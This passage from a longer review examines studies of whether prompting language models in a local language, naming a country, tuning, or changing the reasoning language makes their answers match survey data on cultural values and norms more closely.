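According to the abstract, models fit worse on culturally sensitive topics such as social values. The four questions on this theme ask how important friends are, about neighbours of a different race, about immigrant neighbours, and whether society needs revolution, gradual reform or defence against subversion. Some of ChatGPT's odd rewordings are of these questions. One version of the question about immigrants asks how important it is to have them as neighbours, and one version of the last question asks whether the respondent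 has "a clear opinion" about the attitudes society should adopt. A poor match here may come from the wording as much as from the subject's sensitivity.

The study leaves out many of the subjects on which Egyptians and Americans differ most visibly, such as divorce, abortion and homosexuality. The religious theme has just two questions, one on how often people attend services and one on whether religion is mainly about this life or the next. The security theme includes worries about losing a job and paying for children's education, which many people would discuss freely. AlKhamissi and colleagues didn't rate the themes for sensitivity beforehand, so their results can't establish a general link between sensitivity and poor fit.

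### Anthropological prompting

AlKhamissi and colleagues also proposed a way to improve the fit without changing the language. Anthropological prompting asks the model to reason about a persona roughly as an anthropologist might after long fieldwork. The prompt has four parts:

1. A list of seven things to consider: insiders' and outsiders' ways of seeing a question, cultural context, personal values and experience, socioeconomic background, cultural relativism (no culture is better than another), age and place, and the nuances of the question's phrasing.
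2. The persona, described by the same six traits as before.
3. An instruction to write one paragraph of reasoning based on the list.
4. The question and its options, from which the model picks one.

The experiment tested anthropological prompting on GPT-3.5 in English, with one version of each question. The match with Egyptians rose from 0.483 to 0.510 when scored with partial credit, and from 0.244 to 0.284 when scored by exact match. The results also became more even across social classes and education levels. The ordinary prompt used a majority vote over five attempts, while the anthropological prompt used a single attempt.

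The anthropological prompt's gain of 2.7 points is nearly as large as the 3.1 points that GPT-3.5 gained from prompting in Arabic. However, the anthropological prompt both gave the model advice and had it write out its reasoning before answering, while the ordinary prompt asked only for a number. To test the advice fairly, the experiment would need a third prompt that asks for a paragraph of reasoning without it. Reasoning alone can have a large effect in either direction. In Libovický's tests, it roughly halved a Mistral model's squared distance from Americans when the model sampled its words at random, and doubled that distance when the model always chose the most probable word. AlKhamissi and colleagues didn't report testing the anthropological prompt in Arabic, so it's also unclear whether the two gains would add up.

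### Which Arabic, and which part of the prompt

The Arabic prompts were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that Arab countries share in writing and broadcasting. Egyptians don't speak it in daily life, so AlKhamissi and colleagues expected prompts in Egyptian dialect to produce a better match if the model had seen enough of the dialect in training, but they didn't test this.

El Mekki, Atou and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a test in *NileChat*. They trained a small model further on Egyptian and Moroccan dialect and asked it WVS questions in the local language. For Egypt, its answers matched respondents' answers better than the original model's did on all but two or three of 13 groups of questions. But part of the training text consisted of stories, essays and conversations that a larger model wrote as personas built from Egyptian and Moroccan answers to the WVS. The small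 model had therefore been trained indirectly on some of the survey used to test it. The study also didn't compare dialect prompts with standard Arabic ones.

Researchers can also mistake Arabic speakers for a single culture because they share a written language. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) objects to test sets whose "correct" answers hold in some Gulf countries but are wrong elsewhere in the Arab world. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that many benchmarks wrongly treat culture as static facts or uniform values. Three of the four researchers behind the Egyptian study co-wrote it.

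When the Egyptian study switched prompts to Arabic, it changed both the description of the person and the wording of the question. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) separated these two changes in a similar experiment with matched Saudi and American personas. Its model, JEV, returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. In English, changing the persona from American to Saudi moved JEV's answers in the expected direction by 87% of the difference between the two countries' published scores on six cultural dimensions. In Arabic, the answers moved by only 62% of that difference.

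In Asseri and Asseri's mixed-language prompts, writing the questions in Arabic lowered the figure by about 30 points, while writing the instructions and persona in Arabic lowered it by about 4 points, which could be noise. The study used a single official translation of the questions, so the larger drop may come from that translation rather than from Arabic itself.

More detailed personas also weakened the contrast between the countries. When the persona specified only a country, the answers shifted by 96% of the reference difference in English and 81% in Arabic. With gender and age added, the figures fell to 85% and 57%. If chat models behave similarly, the six traits in the Egyptian study may have hidden some of what the models associated with Egypt, particularly in Arabic.

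## Results across more countries and newer models

Comparisons published since the Egyptian study cover up to 90 societies and models as recent as GPT-5.4. Their conclusions conflict more than their numerical results do. Liu and colleagues conclude that prompting in the local language steers a model towards a country's opinions better than existing methods do. *LLMs and Cultural Values* concludes that naming the country works better than using the local language, and that doing both works no better than naming the country in English.

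### Ten countries, with and without the country's name

Liu and colleagues tested prompts in the local languages of Argentina, Brazil, Chile, China, Germany, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Uruguay and Vietnam. They picked countries where the WVS had used a single language, so that each country's results represent speakers of that language. Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, predicted the percentage of respondents who would choose each answer to 144 questions.

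The English prompts came in three versions. The first named no country, the second told the model to pretend to be from a particular country, and the third also supplied real answers from that country to five survey questions. The researchers then translated each version, including the instructions and examples, into the local language.

Three versions, eight models and ten countries give 240 comparisons between English and a local language. The local language gave the better score in more than 82% of them. If language made no difference, we'd expect about half, so the usual direction of the effect is fairly clear. The sizes of the gains are more informative than this count, which gives a gain of 0.0001 as much weight as one of 0.05. The comparisons also aren't independent, because all eight models were given the same translations.

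| | English, no country | Local language, no country | English, country named | Local language, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, eight models | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| China, GPT-5 | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.895 | 0.898 |
| Germany, eight models | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Germany, GPT-5 | 0.883 | 0.880 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| Vietnam, eight models | 0.809 | 0.837 | 0.815 | 0.840 |
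| Vietnam, GPT-5 | 0.811 | 0.841 | 0.834 | 0.854 |
| Brazil, eight models | 0.854 | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Brazil, GPT-5 | 0.883 | 0.875 | 0.898 | 0.888 |

Averaged over the eight models, asking in Chinese helped about as much as naming China in English, and doing both helped about twice as much. The pattern was similar for Germany. For GPT-5, however, naming China in English raised the score by 0.060, and also switching to Chinese added only 0.003. Switching to German added nothing once the prompt named Germany.

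This doesn't hold for every country. When the prompt named the country, using the local language still raised GPT-5's score by about 0.02 for Japan and Vietnam. For Vietnam, naming the country in an English prompt raised the average model's score by only 0.005, while prompting in Vietnamese without naming the country raised it by 0.028. When the prompt named the country, Portuguese lowered GPT-5's score for Brazil by 0.01, and Spanish lowered it slightly for Argentina and Chile.

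Prompting in Spanish raised the scores of the three Spanish-speaking countries only slightly, even when the prompt didn't name the country. Averaged over the models, the gain was 0.008 for Argentina, 0.006 for Chile and 0.001 for Uruguay. Liu and colleagues suggest that a Spanish prompt brings out the average opinion of all Spanish-speaking countries. Another possibility is that these countries had less room to improve, since their scores in English were already fairly high. That seems less likely, at least for Argentina, because Russia had the same English score, about 0.86, and prompting in Russian raised it by 0.018.

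Some of the gains may only reflect answers spread more evenly over the options, which can raise this score. Liu and colleagues also scored the models' Chinese answers only against China, so we can't tell whether Chinese prompts brought the models closer to Chinese people in particular or to people in many countries.

### Eleven languages and 332,640 answers

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, a 2025 preprint that the journal *Computational Linguistics* published in July 2026, Bram Bulté and Ayla Rigouts Terryn compared models' answers to every prompt with the values of every country. They gave ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, 63 questions in 11 languages. Of these questions, 39 came from the World Values Survey and 24 from Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module, which scores countries on six dimensions, including individualism. The models had to answer with a single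 number, and each answered every version of a question 12 times, for a total of 332,640 answers.

Three of the four prompt versions used the local language. One gave no perspective, one asked for the perspective of a human, and one asked for the perspective of a person of a particular nationality, such as a Turkish person. The fourth was written in English and also asked for the Turkish person's perspective. The researchers excluded the version without a perspective from their comparison with people because models sometimes answered it as machines. GPT-4, for example, sometimes rated leisure time as not at all important on the grounds that an AI doesn't need any.

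They measured the match in two ways. For the first, which I'll call the match across countries, they took one question at a time and checked whether the models gave higher answers for the countries where people gave higher answers. For the second, which I'll call the match with a country's profile, they took one country at a time and checked whether the models gave higher answers to the questions where people there gave higher answers.

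| Average correlation with survey answers | Local language only | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across countries, 23 WVS questions | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Across countries, six Hofstede dimensions | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Country's profile, 23 WVS questions | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

In every row, naming the country in the prompt works better than using its language. When the prompt already names the country, adding the local language clearly lowers one measure, the match across countries, but slightly raises another, the match with a country's profile.

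A simple example shows how both can happen. Suppose that people in three countries average 3, 5 and 7 on a 10-point question, and that a model prompted in English answers 4, 5 and 6 for them. The differences between countries are too small, but the order is right and the correlation is 1. Now suppose that prompting in the first country's language raises every answer by 2 points, and prompting in the third's lowers every answer by 2. The model's answers become 6, 5 and 4, and the correlation falls to −1. The match with each country's profile stays the same, because shifting all of a country's answers by the same amount doesn't change how they correlate with the survey.

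Translation can cause shifts like this on individual questions. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that "having casual sex" becomes something closer to sex with frequently changing partners in the official German questionnaire, and sex outside marriage in the Arabic one.

The study's English prompt for the United States named no country and asked only for a human perspective, so it can serve as a baseline for the other populations, which had none of their own. Its answers had an average correlation of 0.35 with the profiles of the ten other countries. Asking in the local language raised this to 0.44, naming the country in English raised it to 0.52, and doing both raised it to 0.54. Using the local language therefore helped about half as much as naming the country, and added very little when the country was already named.

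The averages don't show how much the results differed between countries. Compared with the English prompt, the local language on its own raised the correlation by 0.28 for India, 0.20 for Turkey and 0.17 for Egypt, but lowered it by 0.05 for Germany and 0.07 for Russia. Russian prompts also matched Russians less well than prompts in the other languages did on average.

The models stayed close to the same few populations whatever the prompt. Averaged over all languages or all named countries, their answers correlated between 0.60 and 0.75 with those of people in Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. The next highest correlation was 0.39, for Brazil. People in the first four countries answer much like one another, so a model that is close to one of these populations will be fairly close to the rest. Prompts in Chinese produced a correlation of 0.38 with Chinese respondents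 and 0.81 with German ones. When told in English to answer as an Indian person, the models correlated 0.20 with Indians and 0.72 with Americans. Using Hindi as well raised the correlation with Indians to 0.33 and lowered the correlation with Americans to 0.68, so the answers were still much closer to those of Americans.

Changing only the prompt's language shifted the models' answers about as much as changing only the named country did, but much of the shift from language had little to do with how the populations differ.

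### Differences between societies shrink by half

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, measured separately whether models put societies in the right order and whether they place them too close together. In the survey they used as a benchmark, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate certain behaviours are in particular situations, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Its 150 scenarios combine 15 behaviours, such as arguing or reading the newspaper, with 10 situations, such as being at a party. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in English, to estimate the average rating that people in a named society would give.

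The study measured compression by dividing the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages. A ratio of 1 means the model's estimates vary as much as the survey averages. The average ratio was between 0.43 (GPT-5.4) and 0.49 (GPT-5), so the models made societies look less than half as different as they were in the survey. Sampling noise in the survey explains little of this, since correcting for it raised the ratios only to between 0.47 and 0.54. Rewording the question or using a scale from 0 to 100 didn't solve the problem.

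The models were also poor at predicting which societies find behaviour more inappropriate. Across societies, their estimates correlated with survey averages at between 0.23 and 0.33, depending on the model, or between 0.26 and 0.40 after correction for noise. Yet the same models were good at predicting which scenarios people within a society find more inappropriate, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.87. Their ratings of these scenarios were also spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people's, so they weren't just avoiding extreme ratings.

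Compression can make estimates more accurate. The less a forecaster knows about a country, the closer their estimate should stay to the international average. When estimates correlate with the truth at 0.27, as GPT-5's did, the squared error is smallest if they vary only 0.27 times as much as the truth does. GPT-5's estimates varied 0.49 times as much. On this rough calculation, which treats the average scenario as typical, they varied too much, and stretching them to the survey's full range would make them less accurate.

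The survey is an imperfect benchmark because its samples aren't nationally representative. On average, 70% of the respondents in a society were students. But asking GPT-5 specifically about university students raised its correlation with the students' ratings only from 0.28 to 0.30. Societies' answers in the survey on three broader values, including belief in God, also correlated at 0.73 or more with their answers in nationally representative surveys.

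Vicario and colleagues found compression in gpt-4o-mini's moral judgments when the prompt's language was the only clue to the country. The answers varied a good deal between languages, but the languages that produced similar answers didn't clearly belong to the same families. The compression was mainly between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries and the rest of the world. Distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly, except between countries that share a language, because their prompts were the same. The model's answers matched people's best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The result comes from a single small model of the GPT-4 generation, but it agrees with Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's.

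### What local languages add in newer models

Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their test in local languages, for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, using the wording that the survey's respondents had read. They named the society in both the English and the local-language prompts, so any gain from using the local language is in addition to the effect of naming the society.

| | Correlation across societies, English → local | Variation ratio, English → local | Average error, English → local |
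|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.24 → 0.33 | 0.46 → 0.58 | 0.90 → 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.15 → 0.27 | 0.41 → 0.72 | 0.90 → 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.41 → 0.82 | 0.66 → 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.30 → 0.43 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.88 → 0.84 |

Every figure improved, but the reductions in error are small, and for all the models except GPT-5 the margin of error includes an increase. The biggest change is in compression. Claude Opus 4.6 went from showing less than half of the survey's variation to about four fifths, but its correlation with the survey rose by only 0.04.

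To find the source of the extra variation, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in English and in each of the four countries' languages. When GPT-5.4 answered about all four countries in the same language, the differences between them were on average about as small as in English. When it answered about each country in that country's own language, the differences doubled. Much of the increase therefore comes from comparing answers across languages. For example, if a model tends to give lower ratings in Turkish than in Portuguese, Turkey and Brazil will look further apart regardless of what the model has learned about them.

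The added variation matched the differences between societies in the survey no better than chance could explain. Eriksson and colleagues calculated how much a model's estimate changes for each one-point difference between societies in the survey, where 1 would be ideal. Using each country's own language changed this figure by −0.07 for GPT-5, 0.16 for GPT-5.4, 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.05 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of these changes is larger than its standard error. With four countries and 28 scenarios, the test could easily miss a modest improvement, but it gives no good reason to think that the wider spread in a model's estimates reflects better knowledge of the countries.

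Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a cleaner comparison, because respondents in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire. A model that fully reproduced the differences between the two countries would again score 1. The four models scored between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic. They essentially failed to distinguish the two countries in either language, even though the prompts named them. Arabic may still move a model's answers towards those of Arab countries in general, as the Egyptian study suggested for two of its models, but here it didn't help the models distinguish one Arab country from another.

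### Smaller errors for richer societies

The models also made smaller errors for more developed societies. Eriksson and colleagues compared the errors with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, education and life expectancy. After they removed each society's general tendency to rate everything higher or lower than the model did, the correlation between the errors and the index was between −0.52 and −0.77. The obvious explanation is that developers train the models on more text from rich countries.

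But the norms of richer societies are also easier to predict, because they tend to be closer to the international average and because people's ratings there differ more from one scenario to another. The models exaggerate the differences between scenarios, so they fit a society better if its people also see large differences. Once the researchers accounted for both properties, the link with development became small for every model, and for GPT-5.4 it reversed, though not significantly.

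Even a steep relationship between a country's wealth and a model's errors is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned less about poor countries. Training data may still matter, because more developed societies tend to have more widely spread ratings (a correlation of 0.71), so the analysis can't cleanly separate the effects of development and spread.

Eriksson and colleagues found a clearer Western tilt when they left out the society's name. Three of the four models then gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States, while Claude Opus 4.6's were closest to its ratings for Australia, followed by the United States. But the ratings given without a society's name weren't especially close to Americans' actual survey answers.

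### Why the studies disagree

The choice of score explains part of the conflict. In Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's data, the same answers make the local language look harmful when we compare countries on one question, but slightly helpful when we compare questions within one country. Liu and colleagues' score differs from both, because more even answers can raise it without raising a correlation.

For Russia, both studies asked in Russian without naming the country. The average score in Liu and colleagues' study rose by 0.018, but the correlation in Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's fell by 0.07. The results for Germany also moved in opposite directions, with a rise of 0.020 in the first study and a fall of 0.05 in the second. A shift towards more even answers could produce this pattern, although neither study tested for one.

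The choice of countries can't explain these reversals, since Russia and Germany are in both studies, but it does affect the averages. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found the largest gains from language in India, Turkey and Egypt, which Liu and colleagues didn't test with local languages. Three of Liu and colleagues' ten countries are Spanish-speaking and showed little gain. A study with more countries like India, or fewer like Chile, could report a noticeably larger effect with the same models.

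Naming the country in the prompt may help newer models more, so that also using the local language adds less. When the prompt named China, switching to Chinese raised GPT-4's score by 0.047 and GPT-5's by only 0.003. GPT-5 also gained less than GPT-4 for Germany, Japan, Vietnam and Brazil, though not for South Korea. This difference between models probably explains some of the disagreement between the two studies, but not all of it, because both tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a version of DeepSeek-V3.

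Size seems to have the opposite effect, at least among weaker models. Liu and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When the prompt didn't name the country, writing it in Chinese lowered the score for China in the two smallest models and raised it in the other four. A model has to handle a language reasonably well before a prompt in that language can help. The results for German were less regular, with losses at 7 and 14 billion parameters and a gain at 72 billion.

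Beyond that point, getting better at a language doesn't guarantee a better match with its speakers. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested this in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. The researchers told models to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic and to write down the replies. Another model then labelled each reply as for, against or neutral. Neutral replies were left out of the score, so seven replies for, one against and two neutral counted as 7/8 support. The researchers correlated these scores with real survey results and checked whether models that did better on language tests also matched people better.

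Rystrøm and colleagues tested whether models that are more fluent in a language align better with the values of its speakers. Greater fluency went with closer alignment in all four languages for Google's Gemma models, but the results were inconsistent for OpenAI's models and the open OLMo models. The researchers adjusted for how consistently each model answered, because noisy answers lower the correlation with people's answers whatever values they express. These mixed results are a reason not to assume that the mismatch will disappear as models become more fluent.

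The studies also gave the models different tasks. Liu and colleagues asked for percentages for a whole population, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn for a single answer from one person, and Eriksson and colleagues for an estimate of an average. A model answering as "a Turkish person" may exaggerate what is typically Turkish in a way that a model estimating percentages wouldn't. When asked to think of an ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields. None of these studies varied the type of answer and the language together, so we don't know how much this matters. Wording can matter about as much as language. When Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 in English how appropriate a behaviour is in a society, instead of how people there would rate it, its correlation with the survey across 90 societies rose from 0.21 to 0.31, nearly as much as it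 gained from local languages in the smaller set of 16.

The results for the newest models conflict less than they first appear to. Eriksson and colleagues' rating scale is 5 points long, so on a scale from 0 to 1, local languages reduced error by between 0.004 and 0.022, and by 0.018 for GPT-5. In Liu and colleagues' study, when the prompt named the country, the effect of the local language on GPT-5 ranged from a loss of about 0.01 in Brazil to a gain of 0.024 in Japan. The two measures aren't identical, but both suggest that once a prompt names the country, the local language changes a recent model's score by at most about 0.02, and sometimes for the worse.

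## How training and the language of reasoning produce the effect

Naming a country in the prompt usually improves a model's answers more than switching to the country's language does. This is odd, because a question in Turkish is already a strong hint that the asker is Turkish. The language of a prompt can affect the answer through the text the model learned from, the way it represents concepts internally, its later tuning, and the language in which it reasons. Researchers have tested some of these links by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. For others, they have only compared finished models, which differ in many ways, so the cause remains a guess.

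### What the training text contributes

A model picks up the opinions in its training text, so its answers in Hindi and English can differ if people tend to express different views in the two languages.

Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, looked for such differences in everyday advice. They asked five open models 20 questions in six languages about subjects such as health, business and education, without mentioning any culture. They then translated the answers into English and had another model decide which of six cultures each answer drew on. It linked most answers to the culture of the language they were originally written in. However, it had to pick one of the six, so a mention of rupees or a trace of Hindi phrasing could decide the label of an otherwise neutral answer.

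Jain and Chopra suggest that the effect of prompt language depends on how much text about a culture exists in its own language. They didn't vary the training text, so their evidence is only a correlation. AceGPT's further training on Arabic did change the training text, but it also made the model less consistent.

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) ran a cleaner but much smaller experiment in *Double Trouble*. They trained 40 models of the same design from scratch, some on English only and others on English plus one of eight languages, including Chinese, Persian and German, and compared how the models represent English concepts. Each model represents a concept as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a position in space. They lined up the spaces of two models using 3,000 common English words, then measured where 1,000 other concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as red versus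 white or individual versus collective. A model that has also learned Chinese might place "wedding dress" closer to red than an English-only model does.

Each bilingual model differed more from its English-only counterpart, on average, than English-only models with different random starting points differed from each other. This held in all 32 comparisons, across eight languages and four ways of matching the training text. The difference remained when both models had seen the same amount of English, and when both had trained for the same number of steps. It was small where words enter the model and largest in the middle layers.

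This intervention is good evidence that text in one language changes the concepts a model uses in another. It doesn't show that the changes follow cultural differences, because the researchers used the contrasts only as reference lines and didn't compare them with any population. They also measured internal positions rather than answers, in models with 310 million parameters, far fewer than a typical chatbot has.

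### Local knowledge that the language alone doesn't bring out

If a model uses many of the same concepts across languages, a question in Persian and its English translation may lead to much the same answer. The opinions that dominate the training text, most of it English for many models, could then appear in both answers. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) cite studies of models' internal workings, some of which find that the shared concepts lean towards English and others that they are independent of any language. Other work has found neurons responsible for producing a specific language, so the sharing isn't complete.

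Their own experiments concern knowledge that a model has but doesn't use. When they asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, which is right for most Japanese pumpkins.

To measure how common this is, Veselovsky and colleagues gave seven models questions with two possible answers, one American and one local, such as whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". They asked either in the local language (Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali) without naming a country, or in English after a sentence such as "I live in Russia". The models usually gave the local answer more often when the prompt named the country, by over 10 percentage points in most cases and by 68 in the most extreme one. The gap averaged 35 points for the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and 22 points for the 27-billion-parameter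 version. Putting one local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or currency, closed much of the gap.

The researchers then looked for the layers where this happens in the smaller Gemma model. They recorded the model's internal state at one layer while it processed a question in, for example, Russian, and copied that state into the model while it processed the same question in English. If the English question then gets the Russian answer, the copied state must carry information about the country. Copying the state changed the answer in a band of layers after the early ones. A similar test with prompts that named the country found a stronger effect in the same band. A prompt in Russian therefore seems to trigger the same mechanism as the words "I live in Russia", only more weakly.

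The researchers also strengthened the signal directly through activation steering. They computed the average difference in the model's internal activity between prompts that named a country and prompts that didn't, then added this difference while the model answered questions in the local language with no country named. On questions about cities, this raised the share of local answers from 43% to 80%, compared with 100% when the prompt named the country. A difference computed only from questions about people's names raised the share for cities to 67%.

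These interventions show that the models had local knowledge that the prompt's language alone often failed to bring out. But this was knowledge of names, cities and customs, and a model could know a country's customs well without knowing how its people divide over abortion. Naming the country also made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped, a problem that steering mostly avoided.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for values. It scored three models' answers on how individualist or collectivist they were. Stating the user's country in an English prompt shifted the answers by 0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations. When the prompt stated the country, switching from English to the user's native language made Claude's answers more collectivist but Gemini's more favourable to personal autonomy. The same language evidently carries different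 cultural signals in different models.

### What tuning adds

Developers usually train a model on example answers after next-word prediction and before preference tuning, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested how much supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning each change a model's positions. They tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, saved copies along the way, and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. They used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

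The example answers had the larger effect. When the researchers tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. When they used Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, neutrality barely changed and support rose by 0.15. The models picked up the positions in their examples. Of the relevant answers, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. The people who built these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to express particular opinions.

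Preference tuning on two popular datasets then changed the models' positions less, although one algorithm still raised support for climate action by 0.27. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style, so training on them does little to change a model's position. Bhatia and colleagues also built a dataset in which the preferred and rejected answers clearly took opposite sides. Training on it with DPO, a common algorithm, changed the models' positions considerably, but PPO, another common algorithm that penalises departures from the starting model, hardly changed them.

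So tuning has been shown to set a model's values, at least in small models. But Bhatia and colleagues used the English part of WildChat and didn't compare languages. Concepts shared across languages make it plausible that positions learned from English examples carry over to answers in Hindi or Chinese, but their experiment doesn't show this.

Comparisons of finished models fit that idea. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models from American companies and ten from Chinese ones on 19 WVS questions about which actions are justifiable and a questionnaire of 36 moral statements. They asked in English and in Chinese, and told the models that they were American, told them that they were Chinese, or didn't mention nationality. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

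The researchers scored each model against individual respondents with a measure equivalent to a correlation. On the WVS questions, the models scored about 0.30 higher against Americans than against Chinese respondents. Asking in the respondents' language raised the score by 0.04, and so did giving the model their nationality. Using a model from a company in the respondents' country raised it by less than 0.01. The moral questionnaire is weaker evidence of a mismatch, because even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese respondents.

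Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about the cause, because the companies don't publish their training data. One possible cause is that about half of the text on the web is in English. Chinese developers may also have trained on the output of American models, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek. Tuning models to be harmless may also bring them closer to Americans, who rated statements about not hurting others higher than Chinese respondents did. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations by comparing finished models.

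*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) also compared English and Chinese prompts. A GPT model and a DeepSeek model each gave significantly different answers in the two languages on two value dimensions, but most of the other comparisons showed no significant difference. This could mean that tuning gives a model one profile in every language, or that the test was too small to detect modest differences.

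Tuning could also shift values that nobody meant to change. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) examined this in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, using activation steering on three small open models. They used the two dimensions on which WVS researchers map countries, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on security and survival to one on self-expression. Each of their 600 dilemmas offered two options, such as supporting or opposing a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. To steer a model towards secular values, they computed the average difference in its internal activity between secular and traditional options, then added this difference to its activity while it answered new dilemmas.

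The models also moved on the dimension that the researchers weren't targeting, by 0.72 to 0.81 units for every unit on the intended one. Adding a description of the target country to the prompt reduced this ratio, most clearly for Llama, where it fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Countries' positions on the two dimensions correlate at 0.47 in the human survey data, so the models may have learned a real pattern. The extra movement is still a problem for someone who wants a model to match a country that doesn't follow the pattern, such as one that is secular but puts security first.

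Dang and colleagues steered the models, which isn't the same as tuning them, and didn't vary the prompt language. Their intervention shows that these values are linked inside the models, but not that the link causes the mismatch with any particular population.

### Separating the question from the reasoning

When a model reasons in writing, asking a question in Chinese instead of English can also change the language it reasons in, so comparing its answers doesn't show which change mattered. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) varied the two languages separately.

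The study used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection of moral questions. In one, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. For each dilemma, the model had to decide whether its author had acted wrongly.

Li and colleagues used language models to translate every dilemma into the other language. They then told the models to reason in either English or Chinese, which gave four conditions:

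- English dilemma, English reasoning
- English dilemma, Chinese reasoning
- Chinese dilemma, English reasoning
- Chinese dilemma, Chinese reasoning

Nine models completed all four, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4. Two others, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, didn't reason in Chinese even when told to.

Let Y(d, r) be the percentage of dilemmas in which a model judges that the author acted wrongly, where d is the language of the dilemma and r the language of the reasoning. With E for English and C for Chinese, the two effects are:

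- Input effect = ½ × ( |Y(C, E) − Y(E, E)| + |Y(C, C) − Y(E, C)| )
- Reasoning effect = ½ × ( |Y(E, C) − Y(E, E)| + |Y(C, C) − Y(C, E)| )

Each formula changes one language, keeps the other fixed, and averages the size of the change over the two ways of keeping it fixed. For example, Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, gave these results on the Reddit dilemmas:

| Author judged wrong | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Chinese |
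|---|---|---|
| Dilemma in English | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Dilemma in Chinese | 57.4% | 30.9% |

Changing the language of the dilemma moved the rate by 2.5 points with English reasoning and 2.8 with Chinese reasoning, so the input effect averages 2.65 points. Changing the language of the reasoning moved it by 21.2 and 26.5 points, so the reasoning effect averages 23.85 points.

Ernie is an extreme case. Across the nine models, Li and colleagues report an average reasoning effect of 7.2 points and an average input effect of 3.5 points on the Reddit dilemmas. On the Chinese dilemmas, the averages are 6.9 and 3.3 points. On average, the models were more lenient when told to reason in Chinese.

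The exact sizes of the two effects are uncertain because the paper's reported averages don't match the rates it lists for each model. Applying the formulas to those rates gives averages of 11.3 and 7.2 points on the Reddit dilemmas, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese ones. The reasoning effect is larger in both the reported and the recalculated averages.

The gap between the two effects also disappears if we count how many individual verdicts changed. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the language of either the dilemma or the reasoning reversed about 18% of verdicts on average. On the Chinese ones, changing the language of the dilemma reversed 16% and changing the language of the reasoning reversed 13%. The overall rate of condemnation moves more with the reasoning language because the reversals it causes go mostly in one direction. On the Reddit dilemmas, about two thirds of them went from condemning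 the poster in English to excusing them in Chinese. When the language of the dilemma changed, more of the reversals cancelled out. The reasoning language therefore matters more for a model's general severity, but both matter about equally to a person with a single dilemma.

### What the experiment changed besides the reasoning

The instruction that set the reasoning language also assigned the model an identity and set the language of its final explanation. It began "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", or the English equivalent. Part of the reasoning effect could therefore come from the assigned identity.

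When the dilemma was in Chinese, Ernie never followed the instruction to reason in English. Yet it condemned the dilemma's author in 43.6% of cases when told to reason in English and in 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. The language of the reasoning can't explain this 12-point difference, because Ernie didn't reason in English in either condition. Among the six models that followed the instruction more than 90% of the time, the effect of reasoning language was 5.2 points and the effect of input language was 3.5, a smaller gap than in the full set of models.

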